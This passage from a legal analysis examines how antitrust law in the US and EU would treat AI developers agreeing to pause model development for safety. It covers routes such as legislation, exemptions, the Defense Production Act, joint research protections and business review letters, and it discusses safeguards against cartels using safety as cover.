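Two recent rulings about casino hotels show that similar antitrust cases can have different outcomes depending on the details. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit revived a case against Atlantic City hotels that used the same pricing software. The plaintiffs alleged that the hotels knowingly gave the software private data, largely followed its recommendations, and acted against their individual interests. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Northern California, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. The AI subscribers would have a stronger case if they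 could show that the developers privately exchanged training plans. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint safety work gives them a reason to ask whether this happened, but they must survive a motion to dismiss before they can demand most of the companies' documents.

Proving a loss may be just as hard. Judge Rita Lin recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that a better search service would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers need similar evidence about models the developers did not build.

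SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and have it arbitrated, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate its part. That decision did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement.

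### Which permission would stop a lawsuit?

Permission from a government agency may leave customers free to sue, and permission in the United States does not protect a company in Europe.

| Route | Whom it binds | Private antitrust suits |
|---|---|---|
| Law that requires pausing | Every developer it covers | Should fail if they attack only what the law requires |
| Express exemption | Courts and enforcers, but no developer has to pause | Blocked for the conduct it covers |
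| Agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The developers that join | Possible, but participants have a defense |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts, in how they judge joint research | Possible, with limits on damages |
| Business review letter | Nobody, though it states the Justice Department's plans | Possible |
| New collaboration guidelines | Nobody outside the agencies | Possible |
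| Joint petition to the government | Nobody, unless the government acts | Blocked for the petition, but not for a private pause |
| Article 101(3) in the EU | EU authorities and national courts, if the companies prove its conditions | Possible in Europe if the proof fails, and unaffected in the US |

### A law that requires a pause, or allows one

A federal law requiring developers to stop after a failed safety test would give an unpaid pause the most legal protection. Developers would not need to make an agreement with one another, and the law would also apply to those that refused to cooperate.

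If the law already required a pause, developers would have little reason to pay for one. In the earlier example, the leader would not need to give its rival $900 million. If it paid the rival to stay out for another three months, the law would not protect that agreement. Congress could compensate the rival from public funds if it thought the burden was unfair.

*United States*, a survey of AI safety rules by the lawyer Tam, describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November. The state laws it describes mostly require safety plans, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection. Amodei continued to press for federal action that month, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation.

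A court could also order developers to stop. On November 12 four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The groups rely on the state's unfair competition law and want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. If the groups won the order, each company would have to comply on its own, without making a deal with the others.

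An express exemption would leave the choice to the developers. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests modeling one on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defenses. But Congress wrote that the act does not permit price-fixing, market division or exchanges about future competitive plans. A close copy for AI would let developers warn each other about a dangerous model but not agree to stop work on similar ones.

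Congress could write a broader exemption for unpaid pauses. To protect the $900 million deal, an exemption would probably have to cover the payment as well as the promise to stop, because courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly. It would also need to override state antitrust laws, or the companies could face the same claims under state law.

Most of the anonymous antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One feared that technology would soon make an exemption obsolete and noted that agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. But an agency could also withdraw the guidance, which makes this flexibility less attractive to a company about to give up months of work.

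### Using the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President work with companies on voluntary agreements to meet a threat to national defense, which Congress defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The government used the section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical goods during the Covid-19 pandemic.

A federal official has to sponsor the agreement. The Attorney General must consult the chair of the FTC and find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A participant that is later sued can defend itself by showing that it followed the agreement and the rules, unless the plaintiff proves that the participant acted in order to violate antitrust law.

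The section could cover an unpaid pause if the President decided that a new AI capability threatened, for example, power grids or military computers. This use would be unusual, because the government normally uses the act to increase the supply of something. A pause limited to the dangerous capability would fit within the act more easily than a general slowdown.

The $900 million deal would be harder to justify, because the Attorney General would have to explain why a reciprocal pause, or a safety contract at a fair price, could not have achieved the same result. If the companies left the payment out of the agreement they submitted, they could not count on the defense to cover it. Using Section 708 would not require a new law, so this route could open quickly if the White House changed its position. Trump's opposition to limits on AI made that unlikely in 2026.

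### Joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that work together on research and some kinds of production. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple that amount. For a project that cost customers $1.5 billion, this would reduce the damages from $4.5 billion to $1.5 billion.

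The act would protect joint testing or an investigation of a dangerous model much better than a pause. Felstead notes that the act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes limits on a participant's other research, unless those limits are reasonably needed to prevent misuse of confidential information. Developers that stop work on one capability while they examine it together could try to rely on this exception if their engineers could not avoid using what they had learned. The exception would not cover a six-month stop to all new models.

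Companies in a qualifying project can pay each other, for instance when one pays for another's laboratory work. But calling a deal joint research does not explain a payment far above the value of the work.

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. This would help with an unpaid pause after a failed test. A paid pause might also qualify if Congress did not rule out payments, but the rule of reason would still apply, so the companies could lose in court and owe damages.

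### Letters and guidelines

Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. The department then states in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. It can change its mind later, and the letter does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general or customers.

A favorable letter would still be useful for a short, unpaid pause tied to an independent test. According to Mondaq, judges in private cases may find the agencies' views persuasive but do not have to follow them. A request to approve a $900 million payment would probably hurt the companies more than it helped them. They would have to describe the deal and hand over relevant documents, which might show how much the leader expected to gain from its rival's absence. If the department objected and they went ahead anyway, they could hardly claim they had not known the risk.

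The Justice Department and the FTC could also write general guidance. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors described "safety zones" for joint work that the agencies would normally not challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as outdated. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented, so he may be more open to new guidance than his remarks about exemptions suggest. By July 2026 the agencies were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), which asked experts what the new guidelines should cover.

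New guidelines could state that the agencies will give a full inquiry to an unpaid pause triggered by an independent test, and to payment for safety work at a fair price. But the guidelines could not change the Supreme Court's ruling in the Georgia bar course case, and a customer could still argue that a payment to stop competing is per se illegal.

### Petitioning the government and relying on EU law

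Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. Developers can therefore campaign together for a mandatory pause and share the cost of the campaign. But if they agree to a private pause while they wait for the law, that agreement doesn't count as lobbying. The Washington defense lawyers in the 1990 boycott case were free to ask the city together for higher pay, but not to withhold their work together until they got it. Paying a rival to stop training would be even harder to defend as a petition to the government.

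In the EU, Article 101(3) exempts restrictive agreements with proven benefits. Companies judge for themselves whether they meet its conditions. The Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions, but national courts do not have to follow it. If the companies fail to prove their case, the agreement is void, and customers who lost money can sue.

An unpaid pause has the best chance of being permitted if it is short, responds to a documented danger and leaves strong competitors in the market. The companies in a paid pause would also have to show why they needed the payment. In the earlier example, the rival loses $600 million by stopping, so the companies could argue that it would not stop for less. That argument does not justify the other $300 million of the payment, and a narrower pause might have needed a much smaller one.

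Developers cannot avoid EU competition law by coordinating without a formal agreement. European authorities can act against coordinated conduct or an exchange of information without proving one, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains in a discussion of pricing software.

### Safeguards against a cartel

Companies could use permission to pause for safety as cover for an ordinary cartel. To prevent this, Felstead would limit any exemption for pauses to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability. The process would be public, and the pause would have a time limit and be open to review. The Mondaq analysis advises companies to define their joint work narrowly, share as little commercial information as possible and keep making their own business decisions. It also recommends rules on who can take part and a check on whether the arrangement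 shuts anyone out.

These safeguards would rule out much of the $900 million deal, which stops all of the rival's new models for six months even if the rival fixes the problem in two. The leader would still be tempted to declare a danger, because it gains $300 million for every month the rival is absent. Someone without a stake in the result would have to decide when a pause starts and ends.

Finding a neutral evaluator may be difficult. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and complained of personal and financial links between Anthropic and METR, another evaluator. A company can pay for an honest audit of its own accounts, but an evaluator that can stop a competitor's work should not depend on the company that would profit from stopping it. Having all the developers share the fee, or having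 the government pay it, would reduce that problem.

A permitted pause would also need a rule about payments between developers. Congress or the agencies could require developers to disclose every such payment, including discounts on computing power and side contracts signed around the same time as the pause agreement. They could also limit payments to an independent expert's estimate of the cost of extra safety work. This limit would prevent some pauses, because a rival that would lose $600 million by pausing will not do it for $200 million. If the danger were serious enough to justify paying the rest, the government could pay it or order the rival to stop.
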